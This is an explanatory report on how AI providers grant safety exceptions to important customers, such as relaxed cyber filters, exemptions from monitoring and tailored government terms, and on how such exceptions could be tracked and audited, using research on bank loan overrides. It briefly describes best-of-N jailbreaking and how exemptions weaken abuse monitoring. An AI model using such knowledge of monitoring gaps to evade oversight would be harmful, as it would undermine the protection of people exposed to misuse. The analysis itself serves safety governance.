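# Safety policy exceptions for important AI customers: how they accumulate and how to track, cap and audit them

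## What a safety exception is and why companies grant them

Companies that sell access to large AI models set rules for what customers may do with them and back those rules with safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use. The model declines some requests, filters stop others, and staff can close an account. A safety exception is an approved departure, for one named customer, from a safety rule that still applies to everyone else. For example, a law firm with confidential files may persuade the provider to stop storing its prompts, or a security company may get a filter turned off.

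A single safety exception usually has a decent reason behind it. But a provider that grants fifty, each sensible at the time, may find that its largest customers no longer work under the written policy at all. Exception creep is this growth in the number or reach of exceptions until practice no longer matches policy. The usual remedies are a register (a list of all open exceptions), a cap on their total and regular audits.

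AI companies publish little about the individual exceptions they grant. Most of the evidence on how exception processes work therefore comes from fields that have used them for decades, such as bank lending, information security, spaceflight and content moderation. These fields all differ from AI in important ways, especially in who gets hurt when an exception goes wrong.

### The safeguards between a customer and a model

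OpenAI describes its protections against the misuse of its models for hacking as layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen traffic, and offline detection. A contract adds a layer before these, and sanctions on the account add one after. An exception can create a gap in any of these five layers.

The contract includes a usage policy that binds every customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its Claude models, forbids designing weapons, tracking people without their consent and breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission, among other things. An exception at this layer changes the wording for one customer and leaves the public text as it is. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor the restrictions in contracts with certain government customers to their missions and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

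Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a request to steal credentials. Because the refusal is trained into the model, the natural exception is access to a more permissive version. OpenAI invited security researchers to express interest in such access.

A blocking filter is separate software, usually a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), that screens requests and answers and stops those it scores as dangerous. Microsoft lets all customers of its cloud service adjust how severe content must be before the filter acts, so this is an ordinary setting and not an exception. Turning the filter partly or fully off requires approval, which Microsoft offers only to managed customers (those with a dedicated account team) and members of eligible programmes. OpenAI grants vetted security workers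 a partial exception, under which its classifiers refuse fewer defensive tasks but still block plainly malicious requests.

Filters act within seconds, while monitoring happens later. Software and human reviewers search stored prompts and answers for patterns that no single request reveals, such as an attack spread over several weeks. A provider can exempt a customer from monitoring by storing none of its prompts and answers, which is known as zero data retention, or by leaving its traffic out of the review. These exceptions leave much less of a record than an exception from filtering does, so it is harder for the provider to learn later that granting one was a mistake.

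The last layer is enforcement against the account. Anthropic lists warnings, throttling, limits, suspension and termination as its possible responses to a suspected violation. An exception here would mean lenience, such as a warning where another customer would lose access, or a promise to call the customer before suspending the account. Of the five kinds of exception, this is probably the easiest to grant without writing anything down, because it consists of not doing something.

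### Terms from lending, engineering and security

Lenders distinguish exceptions from overrides. ABA Risk and Compliance's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), an article for bank compliance staff, defines an exception as any application whose outcome does not fully fit the bank's credit and pricing policies. An override is the narrower case in which the lender departs from the result of its own scoring algorithm. It is low-side if it treats the applicant better than the algorithm would, and high-side if worse. Nearly all exceptions for AI customers resemble low-side overrides, because the people who ask for them want fewer restrictions.

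Engineers call formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement a waiver. In NASA's software handbook, a waiver comes after the agency has placed the requirement under formal control, and a deviation comes before. Usage varies even within NASA. The older slides in its *Waiver Process* reserve "exception" for permanent relief from a requirement that does not apply to the project, and they expressly rule out requirements that are merely too hard or too expensive. By that standard, most AI exceptions would be waivers, because the filter does apply to the customer, who finds it burdensome.

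In security, risk acceptance is a signed decision by a named person to tolerate a known weakness for a stated time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose definitions many security teams use, describes in one of them a management decision to "explicitly accept the risk" of running a system.

NIST defines an authorising official as a senior person who formally assumes responsibility for risk to the organisation, individuals, other organisations and the nation. Signing makes the official accountable for the risk but does not reduce it.

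A compensating control is a substitute measure meant to reduce the risk that an exception creates. NIST says the substitute has to give "equivalent or comparable protection". Extra logging in place of a filter may or may not meet that standard, because logging helps to catch an attacker afterwards, whereas the filter might have prevented the attack.

### Programmes, policy changes and unrecorded exceptions

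A standing programme gives adjusted safeguards to any customer who meets published criteria. One example is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for security professionals. The resulting filter settings may match those from a private deal, but outsiders can read the criteria, and a small firm that meets them qualifies on the same terms as a large one. A company can run such a programme and also negotiate exceptions case by case. An application form for the same programme, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, at one time listed organisations with zero data retention as ineligible and referred them to their sales representative. Anthropic has since opened the programme to some of them.

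A policy change alters the rule for everyone, and it often grows out of exceptions. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's *Why Loan Policy Exceptions Matter* (2020) suggests that a bank's board may want to reconsider a policy if it sees one type of exception granted frequently. Changing the policy can be sensible, but it can also make exceptions disappear on paper. If thirty customers are exempt from a filter and the provider then makes the filter optional for all customers, the number of recorded exceptions falls by thirty while the risk rises.

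The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, tells bank examiners in *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) to assess how a policy revision affects risk whenever a bank makes one in response to the volume of exceptions.

An unrecorded exception is in effect but missing from the exception register, the single list that gives each open exception's owner, reason, compensating controls and end date. For example, an engineer switches a filter off for a two-week trial and nobody switches it back on. In banking, the OCC uses the term "unidentified exceptions" for those that staff failed to spot at the proper time, and attributes them largely to errors, miscalculations, failed reviews and system faults. The regulator has little concern about isolated cases, but says a large number calls for finding the root cause. Unrecorded exceptions are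 a problem for an AI provider because nobody has assessed or accepted the risk.

### A worked example: the security firm and the filter

A hypothetical firm employs forty penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. A hospital has given the firm written permission to attack its network. One tester suspects a flaw in the hospital's login server and asks an AI model to write code that would prove it, but the model provider's cyber filter blocks the request.

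OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that its GPT-6 Astra model, when suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security flaws and develop attacks on them, even against many well-defended targets and without a human directing the details. The filter is needed because a criminal could use this ability as easily as a tester could. The wording of a request seldom shows which of them is asking. For example, OpenAI notes that someone who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" might intend to fix them or to exploit them. It also concedes that such restrictions have created friction for people working in good faith.

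The firm has not broken any rules. Anthropic, for example, permits security testing with the system owner's authorisation and states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. The filter blocks some requests that the policy allows, because nothing in the request proves that the hospital consented. The firm therefore asks for an exemption from the filter, but must still follow the policy.

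If the provider agrees, the firm finishes its work faster and more thoroughly, and the hospital learns of the flaw before a criminal does. Mark Lambert, chief product officer of the security company ArmorCode, told SecurityBrief that verified access lets its teams reason about attack paths in as much depth as an adversary. Lambert has a product to promote, but people in the industry commonly complain that defenders face limits that attackers escape. The provider earns usage fees and keeps a customer who could go elsewhere. In February 2026, OpenAI expected that different companies would soon offer many cyber-capable models, including some that anyone can download.

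The risk falls mostly on other people. Someone might steal the firm's login details, or an employee might turn the unfiltered model on a target that never agreed to a test. Some made-up figures show how the incentives run:

- The provider makes $200,000 a year in profit from the firm.
- The chance of serious misuse through the firm's account is 1 in 500 a year.
- Such misuse would do $150 million of damage, of which the provider would bear a tenth through lawsuits and lost business.

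The expected damage is then $300,000 a year, but the provider's expected share is only $30,000, so granting the exception is clearly worthwhile for the provider financially. Whether it is worthwhile for everyone combined depends on how much the firm and its clients gain, which the provider has little reason to work out.

Compensating controls can change this. Anthropic's programme tier for penetration testers requires phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks, and it allows at most 75 users. Anthropic also keeps data by default so that staff can review automated safety flags, and firms need separate approval to use the access on behalf of clients. If measures like these cut the chance of misuse in the example from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000, the expected damage drops to $30,000 a year and the exception is easy to defend. Nobody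 has published the real probabilities, and they may be impossible to estimate well.

An AI provider deciding on an exception doesn't have the consent of the people at risk, and it won't bear all of the harm if it is wrong. In spaceflight, the people at risk can consent. NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) requires a request that touches human safety to include formal agreement from the actual risk takers or their official spokespersons. An astronaut can sign such an agreement, but the owner of whatever computer a thief might attack next year can't. A bank that makes a bad loan, unlike an AI provider that grants a bad exception, loses its own money first.

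### The case for allowing exceptions

Regulators and engineers with long experience of exceptions advise against banning them, even though a ban would be simpler. The OCC instructs that "Examiners should not criticize a loan solely because it has an exception." A bank writes its standards for a broad range of borrowers, industries and regions, and some sound borrowers will fall outside them. An exception shows that a loan's risk lies beyond the bank's normal standards. That is a reason to look at the facts of the loan, but it doesn't prove that the bank has been reckless. NASA similarly treats requests for relief as "an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements".

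The OCC sorts exceptions into three types. Underwriting exceptions exist when the loan is approved, as when a borrower's debts exceed the policy's limit. Financial exceptions arise during the life of the loan, as when the borrower breaches one of its conditions. Credit administration exceptions are gaps in the paperwork, such as an expired insurance certificate. The AI counterparts would be a filter turned off at signing, a customer whose use later goes beyond what the provider approved, and a security certificate that expired without anyone asking for a new one.

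A complete absence of exceptions can be a warning sign. The OCC notes that it may mean the policy is too liberal or too vague. In its example, a rule allows loans to businesses with a "reasonable" length of operating history, which hardly any loan can violate, so the bank will record few exceptions. A rule that required a specific number of profitable years would produce some exceptions, which the bank could count. Similarly, an AI provider that promised only "appropriate" safeguards for hacking-related requests could report no exceptions. Excessive detail is also a problem, because exceptions then become the norm and hide the trends that matter. A provider that wants clear rules therefore has to accept some exceptions, and it can use the pattern of requests to see where a rule fits badly.

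This part of the argument applies well to AI because it concerns how people write rules. The claim that exceptions are often safe applies less well. A bank can compare the default rates of loans with and without exceptions, which the OCC considers a sound practice. Serious misuse of a model is rarer than default and harder to trace to a customer, so a provider may go years without learning whether its judgement was good.

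Some reasons for an exception are better than others. On NASA's form, a project must explain why compliance is impossible or undesirable, how the risk changes, what other action will manage it, and when, if ever, the project will comply. Matching a rival's offer addresses none of these points, and the Richmond Fed observes that a board may decide that exceptions made to compete with the bank down the street are not in its own bank's interest. An organisation also cannot grant exceptions to the law. NASA cannot excuse a project from federal, state or local regulations, and a customer is still bound by every law on computer intrusion after an AI provider switches off a filter.

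## Where AI providers make exceptions today

Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publicly describe some of the ways a business customer can get weaker safeguards. Most of these arrangements relax the filters or the monitoring. Government contracts can also change what the customer may do with the model, and in 2026 a dispute over one such contract reached a US appeals court.

### Turning off the filters at Microsoft

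Only managed customers and members of eligible programmes can apply to Microsoft to have its filters, which it calls guardrails, turned off.

In *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Bell (2026) describes how Microsoft refused an exception to Trellis, Bell's start-up. Trellis works with sensitive material and had already set Microsoft's filter as leniently as the ordinary settings allow. The filter still blocked a prompt that Bell considered harmless, even after the company cut every passage that might have triggered it. Trellis then applied for modified guardrails. Microsoft rejected the application, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and said it was not accepting applications for managed status at the time.

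This is one customer's account, but the reason matches Microsoft's published rule. The rule makes some sense for safety, since an account team may know a customer well enough to notice a problem. But companies usually assign account teams to customers who spend a lot, and Trellis could not have qualified by showing that its work was safe.

### Exemptions from monitoring

All four providers exempt some customers from part of their monitoring, usually because those customers handle confidential data.

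According to Microsoft's July 2025 description of its monitoring, classifiers score prompts and answers for harmful content, and other software looks for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get round the safeguards. An AI model then reviews a sample of the flagged material. Microsoft employees step in when the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low. If Microsoft approves a customer for modified abuse monitoring, employees no longer do this review. Microsoft warns that without human review "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate", but does not estimate by how much. Accuracy probably falls most in ambiguous cases, because employees would have judged those.

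OpenAI normally keeps logs of prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. It leaves the content out of those logs for customers it has approved for zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring. It directs enquiries about both to its sales team. In return, the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

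OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw the exemption for a particular model and customer, after written notice. It may then keep flagged content and let staff read it, where reasonably needed to investigate or prevent severe risks. This term is valuable because a provider that has promised never to read a customer's content cannot investigate its suspicions.

Some customers need one of these exemptions to choose where their data is stored. A company that wants OpenAI to store its data in Japan or Australia, for example, must first get approval for zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring, and either one reduces OpenAI's monitoring.

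If Google's classifiers detect suspicious activity on an ordinary model, Google may log the customer's prompts, store them for up to 90 days and ask employees to assess them. Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract that larger customers typically sign, are exempt from this logging by default. In August 2026, Google also let customers on its standard cloud terms request an exemption by form, but by November it no longer listed that option for its own models.

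For models it designates as frontier, Google stores logs inside the customer's own cloud environment for up to 30 days. Automated systems can process these logs, but customers with a master agreement are again exempt from human review. The only model Google lists in this class is Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), whose name suggests that it refuses fewer hacking-related requests than the standard version. If so, a customer with a master agreement can have both a model that refuses less and an exemption from human review.

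### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and any later model it judged similarly capable. This monitoring rule applied even to businesses that had zero data retention on older models, but within months Anthropic excused some customers from it.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. A provider that deletes each request as soon as the model answers cannot connect the variations.

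Many customers found the rule hard to accept. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*, news broke on June 10 that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the requirement.

Competition added to the pressure. On August 19, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that customers could keep zero retention. It agreed that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, and announced Private Safety Processing to address them. In this system, automated tools search content that stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn what type of activity the tools found and can act on the account, but do not see the content. Axios presented the announcement as a contrast with Anthropic's policy in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system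 as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

The next day, Reuters reported, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic planned to change its rule. The source said the company had been working on the change with more than 100 customers for months, so OpenAI's announcement cannot have been the only cause.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new system, in which customers can store the 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still searches the data for signs of serious misuse, but it sends warnings to the customer, and Anthropic's staff need not review them. This should work well against someone who has stolen an employee's login details, because the customer wants to stop them. It offers less protection if the customer's managers are behind the misuse.

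Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators classify as globally systemically important. These firms had good reasons to object, since many must follow rules about who may see certain information. But as Anthropic describes it, the consultation included no one representing the people whom misuse would harm.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows eligible customers to have zero data retention until the new system is ready. This is a true exception because the 30-day rule still applies to everyone else. Anthropic or the customer's cloud provider contacts organisations that qualify, and others can request the exemption through a form. It covers internal business use, although some products built on Claude may extend it to their own customers. The exemption is temporary, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Filters, account enforcement and the usage policy still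 apply.

Anthropic describes eligible customers only in general terms, as organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make it difficult to let Anthropic hold their data. The exception is due to last until the new system arrives and has no fixed end date, so engineering delays would prolong it.

The exception has already grown. When Anthropic announced it, it covered Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It now also covers Fable 5.2, which joined the list of covered models on November 9. Exempt organisations can also use Anthropic's programme for security professionals without data retention, which is otherwise a condition of joining. Each extension may be sensible, but the second exempts some work done with relaxed filters, where stored data is more useful for catching misuse.

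### Programmes for security and biology

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access, the tier for penetration testers, is open only to organisations. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and allows at most 25 users per organisation. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for this tier. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in all tiers.

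Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand was delaying Red Team Access reviews in autumn 2026. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

In October 2026, Anthropic listed what it weighs when it refuses: the nature of the work, whether it can verify the organisation, the legal environment, and the customers the work ultimately serves. It takes more care with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because someone might pass on or repurpose the capabilities. Members of Project Glasswing, an earlier scheme that gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's most advanced models, moved into the Specialized tier without new approval for current models. New applicants to that tier go through an in-depth review.

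OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue reduces refusals on some models for everyday defensive work and is open to individuals. Red is for advanced security testing and is open only to organisations. It is the only tier that reduces refusals on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Access to a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires both Red and separate approval. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor probably favours large defenders over small ones.

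A purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak, and approval does not include zero data retention. If a project using GPT-6 Cyber has zero retention and its requests fail, OpenAI tells the customer to check that Private Safety Processing is set up. This suggests that OpenAI requires automated monitoring across requests when it relaxes both refusals and retention. Such monitoring would be a more direct compensating control than Anthropic's temporary arrangement provides. OpenAI concedes in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that its identity and use checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

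Google launched the Fairwind Program in September 2026 to give governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms access to a cyber model. Under the conditions listed in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, partners may use the model only for defence and academic research, must restrict it to their security teams, and must track which employees use it. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team, and Google checks each applicant's background.

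Biology has fewer published schemes. Anthropic names a Life Sciences Verification Program in its usage policy. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organisations whose research purpose fits their institutional mission. Participants must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised life sciences model available to eligible organisations.

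Customers in the biology programme, except some government bodies, must also cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. This gives customers a reason to guard their access, and it also reduces OpenAI's share of the damage, which was already only a tenth in the earlier example. A small laboratory could not pay for a serious accident, so victims would still bear part of the cost.

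### Government contracts and the Pentagon dispute

A clause lets Anthropic tailor its usage restrictions for certain government customers, depending on "Anthropic's judgment" of the remaining safeguards. Anthropic therefore decides whether an exception is safe while also earning revenue from the customer who receives it.

In an older post, Anthropic described "contractual exceptions" that allowed carefully selected agencies to carry out legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to combat human trafficking, uncover covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military action. The other restrictions, including those on disinformation and weapons, still applied. Readers could tell from that post roughly what the agencies had gained, but they can't tell from the general clause in the current policy.

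Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the US government now calls the Department of War, began when the department wanted more than such an exception. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the events from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

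Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

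Courts have disagreed about whether it was lawful to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a judge in Northern California had found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and had called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

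The Washington court ruled on petitions Anthropic had brought under a 2018 procurement security law, not on an appeal from the California judgment. It held, by two votes to one, that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in the department or its contractors continuing to use Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the company was weighing its options.

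An ordinary exception lifts a particular restriction for a particular purpose, and the provider can assess the added risk. The Pentagon's much broader term, allowing any lawful use, would remove all of the provider's own restrictions for that customer and leave only the law as a limit. Anthropic would have had no further requests to judge, even for uses nobody had thought of when it signed.

The case also shows that a provider can refuse a very large customer and that refusing can be expensive. But it is a poor guide to how often providers refuse, because the public heard about this demand when the two sides fell out, and a provider that agrees to a similar demand has little reason to announce it. The Pentagon is also an unusual customer. A bank that dislikes Anthropic's terms can take its business elsewhere, but it cannot declare Anthropic a security risk or order its contractors to remove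 Claude from government systems.

### Which of these schemes are exceptions

Providers' own labels are not a reliable guide, because an application form can lead to either a standing programme or a private decision. The table sorts the main schemes by who can get them.

| Scheme | What the provider relaxes | Who can get it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: modified guardrails and monitoring | Filters, human review | Managed customers, members of eligible programmes | Exception |
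| OpenAI: zero data retention, modified abuse monitoring | Logging of content | Customers whom OpenAI approves | Exception |
| Google: master agreement terms | Prompt logging, human review | Every customer with that contract | Separate rule for one class |
| Anthropic: zero retention on Fable models | The 30-day rule | Eligible organisations, for a limited time | Exception |
| Anthropic: government contracts | Usage restrictions | Certain government customers | Exception |
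| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Cyber filters | Applicants who meet the tier's criteria | Standing programme |
| OpenAI: Daybreak | Refusals | Vetted applicants | Standing programme |
| Google DeepMind: Fairwind | Access to a restricted cyber model | Vetted partners | Standing programme, with partly public criteria |

Microsoft's scheme is a borderline case. Like a standing programme, it has a public application form and a public condition. But Trellis's experience suggests that a customer may have no way to meet that condition, and Microsoft still decides case by case on applications that do meet it.

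Google's master agreement terms are harder to classify. Google wrote its rule to apply only to customers on its standard terms, so no individual customer departs from it. Google's exception register could therefore be empty while many of its largest customers had no prompt logging. Comparing providers by their number of exceptions would rank Google too favourably.

Standing programmes can also contain exceptions. OpenAI says individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, but some "may have access as an exception". Anthropic similarly decided to move Glasswing members into its top tier without a new review.

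The provider decides whether to grant an exception in every scheme in the table. The only outside body with a stated role is the US government, in Anthropic's Specialized tier. OpenAI sends enquiries about retention to its sales team, and Google DeepMind sends Fairwind applicants to their account team. Sales staff don't necessarily decide, but neither company explains in its description of the scheme which employees do, or whether someone without a sales target can overrule them.

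### What the providers leave unpublished

The descriptions of these schemes are meant for applicants, and they explain how to apply much better than what happened to earlier applications. In them, none of the four companies says how many exceptions are now open, how many requests it has refused, or how long an exception lasts on average. The only participant count comes from Google. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) says Fairwind had more than 650 partners at its launch. That figure covers a standing programme and includes partners of very different sizes.

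Laws may require providers to tell regulators more. For now, customers and researchers cannot tell from Microsoft's description of the scheme whether it has turned off its filters for ten companies or a thousand.

A count would also need to come with the exempt customers' share of usage. If a provider exempts ten of its 1,000 business customers from human review, only 1% of customers are exempt, but if those ten send half of all requests, half of all requests are exempt from review.

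The companies' descriptions don't give this share or the revenue that exempt customers bring in. The revenue matters because a provider that earns a fifth of its income from one customer will find it harder to refuse that customer. The closest evidence is Anthropic's list of the companies it consulted about retention, which shows that very large firms helped to shape the new system, but not how much Anthropic's income depends on them.

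## How a single exception is decided: evidence from loan overrides

Whoever decides on a safety exception has to judge whether a customer is safer than the rule assumes. In the earlier example, an account manager who has seen the hospital's written permission for the penetration test has information that the filter lacks, but may also earn a bonus when the firm signs. AI providers' descriptions of their exception schemes don't include the outcomes of past exceptions, so outsiders cannot tell whether knowledge or self-interest influences these decisions more.

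Banks keep better records. A scoring system rates a loan applicant, a loan officer can override the result, and the bank later sees whether the borrower repays. Economists who study overrides distinguish hard information, such as credit scores and company accounts, from soft information, such as a business owner's evasive answer about a lost client. An officer picks up soft information in interviews, and a colleague would struggle to check it. If overrides turn out well, the officer may have known something that the scoring system missed.

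### When loan officers know more than the score

*Rules Versus Discretion in Bank Lending Decisions* (Steffen, Puri and Rocholl, 2012) found that loan officers used discretion widely, especially for existing customers and people of medium credit quality. They relied mainly on soft information when a customer had no credit history, and on hard information, such as heavy use of a credit line, when the customer had one.

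Steffen and colleagues found no evidence that the loans that officers approved at their own discretion performed differently from other loans. The officers may have judged well, or the banks' lending rules may have been too strict for these customers, in which case even an officer with no special insight could have approved the loans safely.

If an AI provider grants nearly every request for a filter exemption and sees no harm from it, the filter may likewise be a poor fit for those customers. A standing programme would then make more sense than a long series of private decisions.

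A study of six Swiss retail banks gives better evidence that officers know something useful. In *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015) examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses by 580 loan officers. All six banks used the same rating model, which works as follows:

1. The model scores the client's accounts, age and repayment record.
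2. The officer answers seven questions about the quality of the client's management and the outlook for the business, marking each as below average, average or above average.
3. The model combines the score and the answers into a rating from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest).
4. The officer can override the rating in either direction, but must file a report giving reasons.

The researchers worked out what rating each client would have received if the officer had answered "average" to every question and made no override. The gap between that rating and the officer's proposed rating measures how much the officer's judgement changed the rating.

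At two of the banks, Brown and colleagues could compare 3,889 ratings with the 161 defaults that followed. Where the officer had the final say, clients the officer had upgraded defaulted less often than clients with similar financial scores. About 12.5% of financially weak clients defaulted, and among these clients a one-notch upgrade was associated with a default rate about 4 percentage points lower. Officers evidently knew things about their clients that were not in the accounts.

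An account manager at an AI provider might have comparable knowledge, such as that the penetration testing firm turns down clients who can't prove they own their systems. But one of the main dangers in the example is theft of the firm's login details, and the manager would learn little about that risk from a good commercial relationship. A loan officer's knowledge of a business bears directly on whether it will repay, while an account manager's knowledge of a customer may have much less to do with how the customer's access could cause harm.

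### What happened when a bank paid officers by volume

The most detailed evidence on pay comes from *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014), which analyses a pilot that a large US bank ran in 2005. The bank had always paid its small-business loan officers a fixed salary. Its competitors had started to pay for performance, and managers of its New England division wanted officers to look for new borrowers.

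The bank cut the fixed salary of about half of the division's officers to 80% of its former level and added a bonus. The dollar amount lent counted for half the bonus score, the number of loans for a quarter and the speed of decisions for a quarter. To remain eligible, an officer had to keep approvals that a later review judged unsatisfactory to no more than 5% of the total.

Past mergers had left the bank with two computer systems for personnel records, and it changed the pay of every officer on one of them. Because this selection was not random, Agarwal and Ben-David compared the two groups in 2004, before the change, and found no significant difference in their applications or decisions. They then compared how each group's results changed from 2004 to 2005. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected both groups equally, such as a stronger economy. The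 data covered more than 30,000 applications and more than 130 officers.

Under the bonus, the number of new loans rose by 31% and the average loan grew by 15%. The officers approved more of the people who would have applied anyway and lent them more money, but did not attract noticeably more or better applicants. In the bonus group, 17.4% of loans were for more than the borrower had originally requested, compared with about 3.5% in the control group.

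Within a year, 5.2% of the bonus group's loans were at least 90 days overdue, compared with 4.2% of loans by salaried officers. That is an increase of 24%, the figure in the abstract of the paper's 2017 revision. After adjustment for differences between officers, industries and months, the estimated increase was 27.9%, given as 28% in the abstract of the 2013 draft. The bank did not charge higher interest to make up for the extra risk.

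The borrowers who received the additional bad loans had credit scores no worse than those of other borrowers. In the 2017 revision, Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers overlooked unfavourable soft information. Credit scores from outside agencies counted nearly twice as much in the bonus group's decisions as in the control group's, while the officers' own risk ratings had almost no detectable influence. An officer who noticed something worrying in an interview presumably had less reason to act on it if the numbers were good enough.

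The earlier draft, *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013), reported that in the same pilot the officers' own ratings counted twice as much in approvals as before, but added no information about who would default. The two versions differ on whether officers used their judgement less or used it badly, but in both, that judgement stopped predicting defaults once the bank paid them for volume.

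For an AI provider, the remedy depends on which interpretation is right. If account managers overlook warning signs, requiring them to list those signs on a form could help. If they slant their assessments to win approval, what they write on the form will be slanted too, so somebody else has to check the facts.

The draft also found that bonus-paid officers approved more applications in the second half of the month, when an extra loan added more to their pay, and that loans from the end of the month defaulted more often. AI sales staff with quarterly targets may be similarly tempted to push an exception through in the last week of a quarter.

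Agarwal and Ben-David also fitted a model to the 2004 loans. It predicted defaults well among the loans salaried officers made in 2005, but not among the bonus group's. It failed mainly on loans larger than the borrower had requested, because few of the 2004 loans were of that kind. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it estimated a customer's risk from a clean record behind the filter, since that record is little evidence of what will happen once the filter is off.

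The bank had two protections, the 5% limit on unsatisfactory approvals and a credit committee at each branch, but neither prevented the rise in defaults. The branch manager sat on the committee with the loan officer, and the manager's pay and career depended on the success of credit decisions. Managers may have relied on what the officers told them about applicants, though the study does not test this.

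Monitoring the results did work. The bank's risk-management division reviewed the pilot every month, saw early in 2006 that defaults were higher than expected, and recommended ending it. Management returned all the officers to fixed salaries.

The data came from one bank in one region during a credit boom, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But an experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper at a commercial bank in India supports the same conclusion. Rewarding loan officers for volume led them to approve more applications, and loan quality fell. Rewarding them for loan quality made them screen more carefully and reduced credit risk, according to Brown and colleagues' summary of the results.

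Taking away officers' discretion does not fully solve the problem either. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a bank that lent on hard information alone. They found that officers paid by volume repeatedly tried to get loans over the cut-off.

### Whether a second approver helps

An obvious remedy is to have someone whose pay doesn't depend on volume approve each decision. The Swiss banks did this for 77% of their ratings. Loan officers' pay and promotion depended partly on how much they lent, while the credit officers who reviewed their ratings had no stake in volume. Each bank's rules set which ratings needed review, based on the loan officer's rank and how much the bank had at risk with the client, so loan officers knew in advance whether someone would check their work.

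Brown and colleagues found that loan officers proposed more favourable ratings when they expected a review. They proposed roughly one in five of the reviewed ratings a notch higher than they otherwise would have. Credit officers seem to have anticipated this, and reversed about one in six overrides. But they rarely corrected generous answers to the seven questions about management and outlook, which are harder to check. Experienced loan officers mostly inflated those answers, while less experienced ones relied more on overrides. After a correction, loan officers were no more cautious with their next rating.

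The reviews didn't make the ratings detectably better at predicting defaults, which is discouraging because many organisations rely on this control. Loan officers' upgrades predicted fewer defaults whether or not anyone reviewed them, and credit officers' corrections added no measurable information.

With only 161 defaults in the data, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The banks also chose which ratings to review, so other differences between them might explain some of the inflation. At the only bank with large numbers of both reviewed and unreviewed ratings, the inflation was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for officers' experience.

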